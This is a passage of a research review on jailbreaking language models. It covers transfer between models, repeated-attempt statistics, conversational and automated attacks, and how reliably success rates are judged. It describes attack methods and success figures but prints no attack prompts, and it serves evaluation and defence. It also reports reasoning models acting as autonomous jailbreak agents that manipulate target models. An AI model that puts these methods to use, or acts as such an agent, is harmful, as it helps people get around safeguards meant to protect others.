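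Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, investigated why some attacks transfer between models and others don't. They applied 33 known jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 adversarial inputs. They then sampled ten answers to each input from each of 20 open models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. A judge model scored each of the more than two million answers from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

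They defined an input's *strength* on a model as the average of the ten scores. An input succeeded on a model if the best of the ten answers scored at least 0.5. To compare two models, they fed both of them 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, which 100 others had the most similar representations. If *G* and *G*′ are the resulting sets of links for the two models, their similarity is

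|*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|,

the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in either.

The researchers measured how well an input's strength on a source model predicted its success on a target model, for all 380 source-target pairs. Their measure was the probability that a successful input had scored higher on the source than an unsuccessful one, so 0.5 would be no better than chance. Prediction was better when the two models were more similar. It was also good for some dissimilar pairs, but it was never poor for highly similar ones. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect it to hold for larger models too.

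Similar models might share weaknesses for some other reason, so Angell and colleagues also ran a causal test. In three pairs of models, they made the source and the target more similar. Jailbreaks that were strong on the source then succeeded more often on the target, whether they came from the fixed collection or were newly made for the source.

These results are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues, although the two groups measured similarity differently. Angell and colleagues compared only which prompts lie near each other, and rotating a whole representation doesn't change that. Two models that differ only by a rotation would therefore get a perfect score on this measure. A soft prompt would still fail to transfer between them, but a text jailbreak would transfer because each model converts the text into its own representation.

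Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in what safety training covered, and therefore recommend safeguards outside the model. Their conclusion goes further than their evidence. Models trained on similar text may have both similar representations and similar gaps in their safety training, and those gaps could be why a jailbreak transfers. The causal test makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because making one model resemble another probably changes more than the single layer at which the researchers measured similarity.

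Ball and colleagues studied what a suffix does inside a model. They used GCG to compute 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions on four small open models, 10,000 suffixes per model, and tried each one on the other questions. Their main tool was the *refusal direction*, the average internal state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. When a model's state points strongly in this direction, the model tends to refuse. If *v* is the refusal direction, *a* the state for a request alone and *a*′ the state after adding a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

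*a* · *v* − *a*′ · *v*.

Suffixes that pushed the model's activations further from the refusal direction worked on more questions. Questions that activated the refusal direction only weakly before the suffix was added were easier to jailbreak. Changes in other directions had a smaller effect, which varied between models.

The similarity between the question a suffix was made for and the question it was tried on explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. A suffix sometimes failed on its original question but worked on others. This helps explain how a single suffix can be universal, because it acts on a general tendency to refuse rather than on the topic. Most of these measurements concern transfer between questions within one model, so they are only indirect evidence about transfer between models.

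When the researchers moved suffixes between two of the models, those from Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a similar pattern with conversational attacks. Attacks developed on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, but those developed on other models had much less effect on the largest. An attack that gets past strong resistance is probably more than strong enough for a weaker target. This puts someone attacking a frontier model at a disadvantage if every available surrogate is easier to break than the target.

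### When attacks fail to transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, challenged the idea that machine-found strings work on most models. They tested such strings on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. The strings rarely worked on models trained by preference optimisation, a group of methods that includes RLHF, but models trained only on example answers were much less robust. The paper was later retitled, more cautiously, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

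If preference optimisation does protect against these strings, that would help explain the uneven results of 2023, because Vicuna's developers trained it on example conversations. But Zou and colleagues had reached an 84% success rate on new requests when they attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat directly, and Meta trained that model with RLHF. The two groups may have searched differently or counted successes differently. Angell and colleagues warn that weak judges exaggerate transfer because they often count any answer other than a refusal as a jailbreak, even if it is harmless.

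The clearest failures to transfer involve images. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models that accept images and text. They used gradients to compute images that would make a model answer harmful requests. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, usually for many different requests, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. An image computed against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none of the others.

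Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks transferred only between near-copies of a model. In one experiment, several models started from identical weights and trained on overlapping data. An image made for one of them raised the others' scores for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. In another, they attacked a model early in its training and tried the image on later versions. By the third pass through the data, the score had fallen to about 40%, not far above the 30% the model scored without an attack. Images computed against eight close relatives of a target transferred strongly, with one exception, but this method wouldn't help an attacker without access to such relatives. The researchers stress that they mostly failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, and do not claim that none exist.

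Gupta and colleagues attribute the failures to how these models handle images. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a small adapter converts those numbers into a form the language model can use. No two models they compared had similar representations of the same images just after the adapter, so to the language model, an image resembles a soft prompt more than text. Attacks made directly on the representation after the adapter did transfer, which suggests that the adapters are the obstacle.

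Besides the linear model, the explanation needs the assumption that models respond differently to fine detail in images even when they describe ordinary pictures in much the same way. Pixels are inputs just as words are, so if two models computed the same function of an image, a change to the pixels would transfer perfectly. Schaeffer's results with near-copies fit this assumption, because even a little extra training reduced transfer.

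It is less clear whether the explanation covers models without an adapter. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024), Rando, Korevaar and colleagues attacked Chameleon, which converts images into tokens and processes them together with the text. Their images made the attacked models give harmful information for 72.5% of prompts. Gupta and colleagues say these images didn't transfer between models either. They suspect the same cause, but their experiments didn't include this type of model.

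### The evidence from 2026

For images, recent results seem to conflict. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents an attack designed to transfer, developed on an open surrogate model with 7 billion parameters. The attack succeeded 26% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 24% for the same requests without it. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate was 20% with the attack and 30% without it. The paper attributes the weak transfer to the difference in size between the surrogate and the targets, since larger surrogates had done better in earlier tests. The researchers lacked the computing power to try a surrogate of frontier size.

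*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents O-Attack, a method that prepares adversarial images without querying the target models. It succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten frontier models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Two earlier methods reached 36.2% and 44.0% with the same surrogate models.

The two papers measured different things. O-Attack mainly makes a model misread a picture. In one example, six commercial models described an altered image as a market scene. The attack only has to make the image look like something else, without overcoming a refusal or steering the language model towards particular words. Image encoders trained on similar pictures and captions can share such mistakes, as image classifiers do. O-Attack's high success rates are therefore compatible with the failures Schaeffer reported.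 They still matter for safety, because Nie and colleagues also used the method to get unsafe images past content moderation. Letting the models reason for longer was not a reliable defence and sometimes made the attack more effective.

Text jailbreaks transfer to recent commercial models, but at very different rates. *ContextualJailbreak* replayed attacks from open models unchanged, and average success across two Claude models was at most 16.2%. In a preliminary test, *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) measured 21% success on proprietary models.

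Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues report much higher figures in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026). They developed attacks entirely on an open model and tried them on two sets of harmful requests. The attacks succeeded for 69.9% of requests in one set and 57.0% in the other on GPT-5.4-Nano, and for 52.4% and 32.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant target. An automatic judge decided which prompts worked, and a request counted as a success if any of five candidate prompts did, so a single prompt would have succeeded less often. Both targets are the small, cheap models in their ranges, and the results may not hold for the larger ones.

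*JailBound* (2026) compared how well attacks made for a single model, Qwen2.5-14B, worked on many models. The average success rate over two versions of the attack was 60.6% on Qwen3.5-9B, 41.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and 24.0% on Llama-3.2-11B. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had the lowest rates, with Gemini models in between. Similarity between models in the same family may explain part of this pattern, since several of the most vulnerable targets were other Qwen models. But some Qwen models resisted better than some Llama models, and Vicuna and OpenChat, which belong to other families, were also among the most vulnerable. How well each developer trained its models to refuse probably matters at least as much. The low rates for closed models may also be partly due to filters around them.

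### A jailbreak that outlived its model

The simplest kind of transfer is from a model to its successor. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the research organisation FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*). When they asked plainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, the model refused every time. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request.

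The attack needed only the ability to send messages through DeepSeek's official interface, and the researchers estimated that it took about 15 minutes of effort. The jailbroken model's answers were also useful, as it kept nearly all of its normal performance on biology, chemistry and coding tasks.

Two versions from the same developer probably have much in common, so the research on similarity suggests some transfer between them. But Struppek and colleagues didn't measure how similar the two models were, and a more ordinary explanation is possible. The jailbreak was public before the new model came out, and DeepSeek either hadn't trained the model against it or had tried and failed. The perfect score on plain requests didn't reveal this weakness.

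DeepSeek released a newer version of V4-Pro in August and paid for an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but could not revise or veto the findings. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the evaluation found the August version safer than the previous one but still fragile against attempts to bypass its protections. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, also reports improvements and safeguards that users can bypass.

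## What does an attacker gain from repeated attempts?

The old DeepSeek jailbreak worked on the first try. Most attempts against better-defended models fail, so an attacker's chances depend heavily on how many they can make.

### The basic formula

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p*, and that the tries are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

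1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each try independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and over 99.9% after 1,000. When *p* is small, this chance depends almost entirely on *p* multiplied by the number of tries. If a developer reduces *p* from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success, so 1,000 tries still give a 63% chance.

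Measured success rates usually rise more slowly over repeated attempts than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the tries were independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% with one try and 78.6% by the 200th in one setting, where independent tries would have given almost 100%. These attacks were prompt injections, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks.

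In a more restricted setting, the attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts, but that doesn't prove it can't work. If the attempts were independent, an attack with a 1.5% chance of success per attempt would still fail 200 times in a row in about one in 20 such tests.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of repetition alone. A program made random surface changes to a harmful request, sent the altered version to the model, and repeated this until it got a harmful answer or ran out of tries. It did not use failed attempts to guide later ones. The researchers tested 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and people checked every answer that an automatic judge flagged.

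Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to one of 159 requests (0.6%) when each was asked once in plain words. The figure rose to 41% with 100 altered versions of each request and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% with 10,000. These models are long out of date, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Changing the wording mattered more than repetition alone. After 500 tries on GPT-4o, the altered requests had a success rate of 56%, about 22 times the rate for repeating the unchanged request. But few of the successful prompts worked reliably. Sending them again produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time.

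### Why real curves rise more slowly

Some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Hughes and colleagues found that the order of difficulty was similar across most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. An average success rate hides these differences. Suppose that half of the requests have a 10% chance of success per try and the other half 0.1%, for an average of about 5%. If every request had that average chance, 99% would succeed within 100 tries. With the actual split, nearly all of the easy requests would succeed but only about a tenth of the hard ones, or about 55% overall.

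Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out what happens when difficulty varies continuously. Let θ be the chance of success per try for a randomly chosen request. They assume that θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average failure rate after *k* tries is then

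E[(1 − θ)ᵏ] ≈ *C* · *k*⁻ᵅ,

where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. After *k* tries, nearly all requests with θ well above 1/*k* have succeeded, and nearly all those with θ well below 1/*k* have not. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of requests with θ below 1/*k*. Close to zero, the beta distribution makes that share proportional to (1/*k*)ᵅ.

A small α means that many requests are almost impossible to jailbreak, so the average failure rate falls slowly. If α is 0.4, ten times as many tries reduce the rate to 40% of its previous value. For a single request with *p* = 1%, by contrast, going from 100 tries to 1,000 reduces the chance that every try fails from 37% to 0.004%.

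Feng and colleagues used this result to predict success after 1,000 tries from 100 tries per request. They tested it with three attack methods and two judges on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, and their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. Applying the basic formula to each request's observed success rate gave an average error of 12.04 points, mostly because its predictions were too low. If a request fails in all 100 tries, its observed success rate is zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed.

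The number of tries can also change which attack looks more dangerous. On GPT-4.1 mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that failure falls as a fixed power of *k*, the number of tries. His model has fewer extremely hard requests, and its exponent grows slowly with the number of tries. If he is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent would underestimate a very persistent attacker's success. His model, fitted to at most 100 tries, predicted the results at 10,000. But he tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of his experiments altered the models' internal numbers, which a black-box attacker can't do. Hughes and colleagues' earlier power-law forecasts were too low for the models with the highest final success rates, which hints at the same effect.

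### When another try isn't a new chance

Repeated attempts also help only if the responses can differ. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 100 attempts in one of their experiments amounted to a single attempt, because they had sent the same prompt each time to a model set to answer without randomness. They repeated the experiment with random sampling and now recommend counting distinct responses as a check.

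How much repetition helps also depends on the defence. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on Gemma 2 9B. One stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, and the other, a safeguard classifier, stopped 95.6%. If attempts were independent, an attacker making up to 100 attempts per request would have succeeded on 18% of requests against the first defence and 99% against the classifier. The actual figures were 12% and 10%, so the defence that stopped more individual attempts did no better against a persistent attacker.

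The researchers' explanation is that the first defence asked the target model to judge the request and answer it in one response, so each new try gave the model another chance to judge wrongly. A separate classifier with no randomness always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating the prompt.

Providers can also limit *k* by blocking accounts. If *p* is 1% and the provider blocks an attacker after ten tries, the attacker's chance of success falls to under 10%, unless they can open more accounts.

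### Estimating rare failures

A provider has a similar problem with its total traffic. If query *i* produces a harmful answer with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer among *n* queries is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

A few queries with unusually high probabilities of producing a harmful response can account for most of the risk from repeated attempts, and a small test may not include any of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict these extremes in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated the probability *p* that each test query would produce a harmful response and converted it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls approximately linearly as ψ increases. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to much larger numbers of queries.

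Researchers tested a method for forecasting risk at large numbers of queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to help a developer decide whether a risk is negligible, but not to set an exact limit.

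The method's fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test. Its forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and an attacker who adapts to the model's replies breaks that assumption.

### What conversation adds

The Best-of-N program discards every failed reply. In a conversation, the attacker can use a reply to learn what the model refused and how much it will still discuss, then adjust the next message. The probability of success therefore varies from turn to turn. It may rise as the attacker learns, or fall if the model detects the attacker's goal. The model's earlier answers also remain in its input, and models tend to continue a pattern of compliance, as many-shot attacks showed.

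*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published by Cisco in May 2026, tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 attacks within longer conversations. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need more testing and protection. The table shows attack success rates for some of the models.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
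|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

For most of these models, conversation made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 was more than twice as vulnerable in conversation.

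The Amazon results show that the two columns differ in more than the number of turns. An attacker who is allowed several turns can always stop after the first, so the option of continuing can't make the best possible attack weaker. The lower rates must come from other differences between the two sets of attacks, which could also have inflated or reduced some of the increases.

The conversation figures are for individual attacks, and each conversation contained almost five on average. The share of conversations with at least one success may have been higher. Cisco also chose many prompts because they were difficult for models, and it tested the models without the filters a finished product might add, so the rates aren't estimates of how often real users succeed.

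TEMPEST is an automated attack that runs several conversations at once and abandons the least promising. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested it on ten models in December 2025, none of them a closed flagship model, using the same 100 harmful requests for each. The attack succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests for six of the models. For the other four, it succeeded on 78% of requests for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, 73% for the larger GPT-OSS 120B, 55% for MiniMax M2 and 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

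The attack rarely needed more than one turn against the weakest models. Mistral Large 3 complied after one turn on average, and Gemma 3 12B after 1.1. The attack's 100% success rate against both is evidence of poor resistance to the opening prompt, not of a special weakness in long conversations. Persistence mattered much more against the more resistant models. Over the whole test, the attack sent 8,038 messages to GPT-OSS 20B, compared with 115 to Mistral Large 3.

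Young found no relationship between a model's size and its resistance, although ten models are too few to rule one out. Reasoning before answering seemed to help models resist. The attack succeeded on 97% of requests with the standard Kimi K2 and 42% with Kimi K2 Thinking, and Cisco saw a similar drop when it turned on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast. These attacks didn't target the reasoning itself, so the results are consistent with the earlier finding that attackers can exploit long reasoning.

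The success rates are probably somewhat too high. Young used DeepSeek V3.1 to write the attacks and also as the main judge. In a sample of 500 conversations, a second judge agreed with DeepSeek 78.8% of the time. When they disagreed, DeepSeek was more than twice as likely as the second judge to have rated the answer harmful.

### Language models as attackers

TEMPEST combines an attacking model with a program that manages the search. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested whether reasoning models could carry out attacks without such a program. They gave four models written instructions and a harmful goal from a set of 70, then let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. Three other language model instances graded every answer from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to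 follow.

The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 goals produced a top score in at least one of the 36 combinations of attacker and target. It isn't the chance that a particular attacker succeeds against a particular model.

Results varied widely between attackers. DeepSeek-R1 drew a top-scoring answer from at least one target for 90% of the goals, Grok 3 Mini for 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71.43% and Qwen3 235B for 12.86%. Qwen often revealed its plan to the target or confused its role with the target's. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to at least one attacker for 90% of the goals, GPT-4o for 61.43%, o4-mini for 34.29% and Claude 4 Sonnet for 2.86% (two of 70).

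Hagendorff and colleagues ran two control experiments. When they sent the harmful requests directly to the targets, even the weakest target gave top-scoring answers to only about 4% of them. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, as the attacker on a random subset of goals, only four of 900 answers got the top score. They conclude that the attack requires reasoning, but one non-reasoning model is limited evidence for that, and Qwen's failure shows that reasoning alone isn't enough.

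The attacking models were also only partly autonomous. The researchers had refined their instructions in advance and suggested ways to persuade the targets. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target didn't seem able to succeed. The attackers mostly used the suggested approaches and showed little creativity. The experiment shows that a model can apply a person's attack strategy many times without further supervision.

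The grading was fairly reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as attacker, target and judge, which could have introduced bias, but its average scores closely matched the researchers' on 100 randomly selected answers. Nobody could check whether all of the harmful instructions were accurate.

### Will attackers fall behind?

If models can replace human attackers, the attacker's ability relative to the target's matters. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* tested this on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The researchers removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would agree to attack, then used them against 29 targets. They tried four published attack methods on 50 harmful requests, allowing up to 25 tries per request, and kept the best method's result for each pair.

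They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, the capability gap is

δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)).

The attack success rate *s* followed an S-shaped curve. For the typical target,

logit(*s*) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

An attacker as capable as its target would succeed on about 31% of requests. The success rate would be about 73% if the attacker scored 82% and the target 62%, and about 7% if the scores were reversed. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family also gave good predictions for closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google that were not used in the fit.

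Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, probably because they had unusually heavy safety training. Capability is therefore only part of what makes a model resistant. The researchers left these four models out of the typical curve, so it describes models with roughly the usual amount of safety training for their time.

From this curve, the researchers forecast that attackers of fixed skill, including people, will become less effective as models improve. They assumed that humans score 89.8% on the exam, which gives a human attacker a predicted success rate of 64% against a model that scores 80%, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 2% against one that scores 98%. The forecast is weak at the top of this range because a rise from 95% to 98% cuts the predicted success rate by about four fifths, yet those few extra questions probably don't measure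 a model's ability to resist manipulation.

Later evidence only partly supports the forecast. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that old disguises had almost stopped working, but that persuasion worked better against the newest model than against its predecessor, though with a different attacker model. Cisco's results fit the forecast less well, since they show that more capability doesn't guarantee more resistance, even within one product family. In conversation, attacks succeeded on GPT-5.4 24.68% of the time, about twice as often as on its smaller versions, Mini (12.18%) and Nano (12.61%).

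Exam scores may also be a poor measure of an attacker's skill. A survey, *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), describes attackers with only about 1 billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models after special training. The capability study addresses this objection by arguing that such attackers often work poorly on newer targets. If so, their advantage may last only until the next generation of models, unless the attackers are retrained.

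Human attackers can also improve, because they learn from each success, share what they find and can use AI models. Nasr and colleagues found that human experts still outdid automated attacks in 2025. The forecast is most plausible for an attacker who keeps using the same methods without help. An attacker who can switch to a better model may become more effective against an unchanged system. The capability study therefore recommends that providers retest their deployed models whenever a much stronger open model appears.

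## How is success measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Published success rates depend heavily on what researchers count. In this table of invented results, a tester tries each of four reusable attacks once on five harmful requests. A "useful" answer helps with the harmful request, and a "useless" one neither refuses nor helps.

| Request | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
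|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal | Useless | Useful | Refusal |
| B | Refusal | Useless | Refusal | Refusal |
| C | Useful | Useless | Refusal | Refusal |
| D | Refusal | Useless | Refusal | Useless |
| E | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Useful |

The model failed to refuse in eight of 20 attempts, a success rate of 40%. The rate is 15% if only useful answers count. For each of the five requests, at least one attack avoided a refusal, so the success rate per request is 100%. Three of the requests got a useful answer (60%). The tester could also count universal jailbreaks. Attack 2 avoided a refusal on four of the five requests, so it qualifies if any non-refusal counts, but no attack qualifies if answers have to be useful.

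### Attempts, requests and universal jailbreaks

The term "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that work. But as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, most published rates give the share of requests for which the attacker succeeded. With *n* requests and up to *k* attempts on each, the usual rate is

ASR(*k*) = (requests with at least one success in *k* attempts) / *n*.

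More attempts can only raise this rate, so a comparison between two attacks is fair only if both had the same *k*. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which one attack scored 89% with 392 attempts per request and the other scored 31% with one. Over 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the two figures don't establish which attack is better.

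The same researchers sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. When Chu and colleagues tested 17 published jailbreaks on the same model, also with about 50 tries, the best reached 88%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that a jailbreak should be called effective only if it beats repeating the plain request.

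The number of tries can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna that scored 64% and 32%. They then allowed each attack at most five answers per request, which gave the leader fewer tries and the other more, and the scores changed to 16% and 66%. This change also removed most of the leader's starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

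Counting universal jailbreaks avoids some of these problems, because an attack has to work across many requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looks for such attacks in its comparison of flagship models from four companies. The count still depends on how many requests an attack must work on and how much time and money the testers spent searching.

### Refusal phrases and the origin of StrongREJECT

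The simplest judge is a program that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without one as a success. Using this method, Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate across three small open models for attacks that translate requests into less-used languages. The rate for the same attacks was 2.7% when a model scored the answers for usefulness. When the researchers read Vicuna's final answers, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

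The practice of scoring jailbreaks for usefulness goes back to Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for translating requests to GPT-4 into Scots Gaelic, and mostly got vacuous or incoherent answers. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, contains 313 harmful requests and instructions for a model judge. The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is. With both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

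(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c*)/2.

A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges' scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers to jailbroken requests. Five people rated each answer, and the researchers used the median as the human score, also converted to a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, a positive bias means the judge overrated the attacks on average. The error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, in either direction.

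| Judge | Bias | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4 with earlier instructions | +0.208 | 0.262 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT's instructions | +0.012 | 0.077 |

Refusal-phrase matching ranked the jailbreaks in roughly the reverse of the order people gave them. HarmBench's classifier, which another group developed at about the same time, did almost as well as StrongREJECT. These results are for the models and attacks of 2024 and the particular judge model used. Nguyen and colleagues used StrongREJECT's instructions with a different judge model, and note that the original accuracy checks don't carry over to it.

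### How reliable are model judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports much worse results. It used 6,642 human labels to check judges on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier was right as little as 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain requests. For another judge, the chance that a harmful answer scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

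The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Souly and colleagues' sample included many answers that were easy to recognise as harmless. The 2026 study used only answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases. Its figures therefore understate how often judges are right overall. They do describe the answers that matter most for a success rate, since every reported success is an answer that some judge flagged. By the study's own counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round, but its other figures fit this reading.)

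A judge can be right about most answers and still produce mostly false alarms when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, then among 10,000 answers the judge flags ten harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones. Repeated attempts make this worse, because a request counts as a success if the judge flags any of its answers. With 100 tries on a request that the model never really answers, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

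False alarms matter most for methods such as Best-of-N, which generate thousands of answers and stop at the first one the judge flags. In one of the 2026 study's comparisons, Best-of-N fell from the strongest attack to the weakest when the researchers corrected for false alarms. The rates that Hughes and colleagues reported for Best-of-N in 2024 are less vulnerable to this problem, because people checked every flagged answer. Using several judges doesn't reliably fix it, because the judges in the 2026 study were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. Results became more reliable when the researchers collected several flagged answers per request.

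Judges can also miss successes. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight model judges sort the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish, using the same instructions. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On 900 answers from a second model, Llama 3.1 8B labelled none as compliance, while Claude Opus 5 labelled 179. Llama still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78.0% of those 900 answers, because most were clear refusals that any judge would recognise.

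The small judges went wrong mainly by labelling harmful answers as evasive when they were presented as fiction or history. Even without the three small judges that had this problem, the highest compliance rate was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of answers, which is still a large difference for anyone comparing two papers. *MultiBreak* (2026) similarly reports that two recent judges built for safety work gave success rates that differed by about 30% on two of the models tested. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), model judges are also better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance.

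Comparisons between models suffer when a judge makes different mistakes on each model's answers. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is

*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones as harmful, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the second, it flags 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge flags more of its answers, both harmful and harmless. Something similar happened with Claude 2.1, which had a harmless way of responding that judges often mistook for compliance.

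### People and experts as judges

Human ratings are the usual standard for testing model judges, but human raters often disagree with each other. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of raters agreed on 85.0% of the sampled answers from one set and 78.9% from the other. The raters also found more compliance than the reference judge, 27.1% against 16.5% in one set and 28.2% against 14.9% in the other. These estimates are imprecise because the samples were small.

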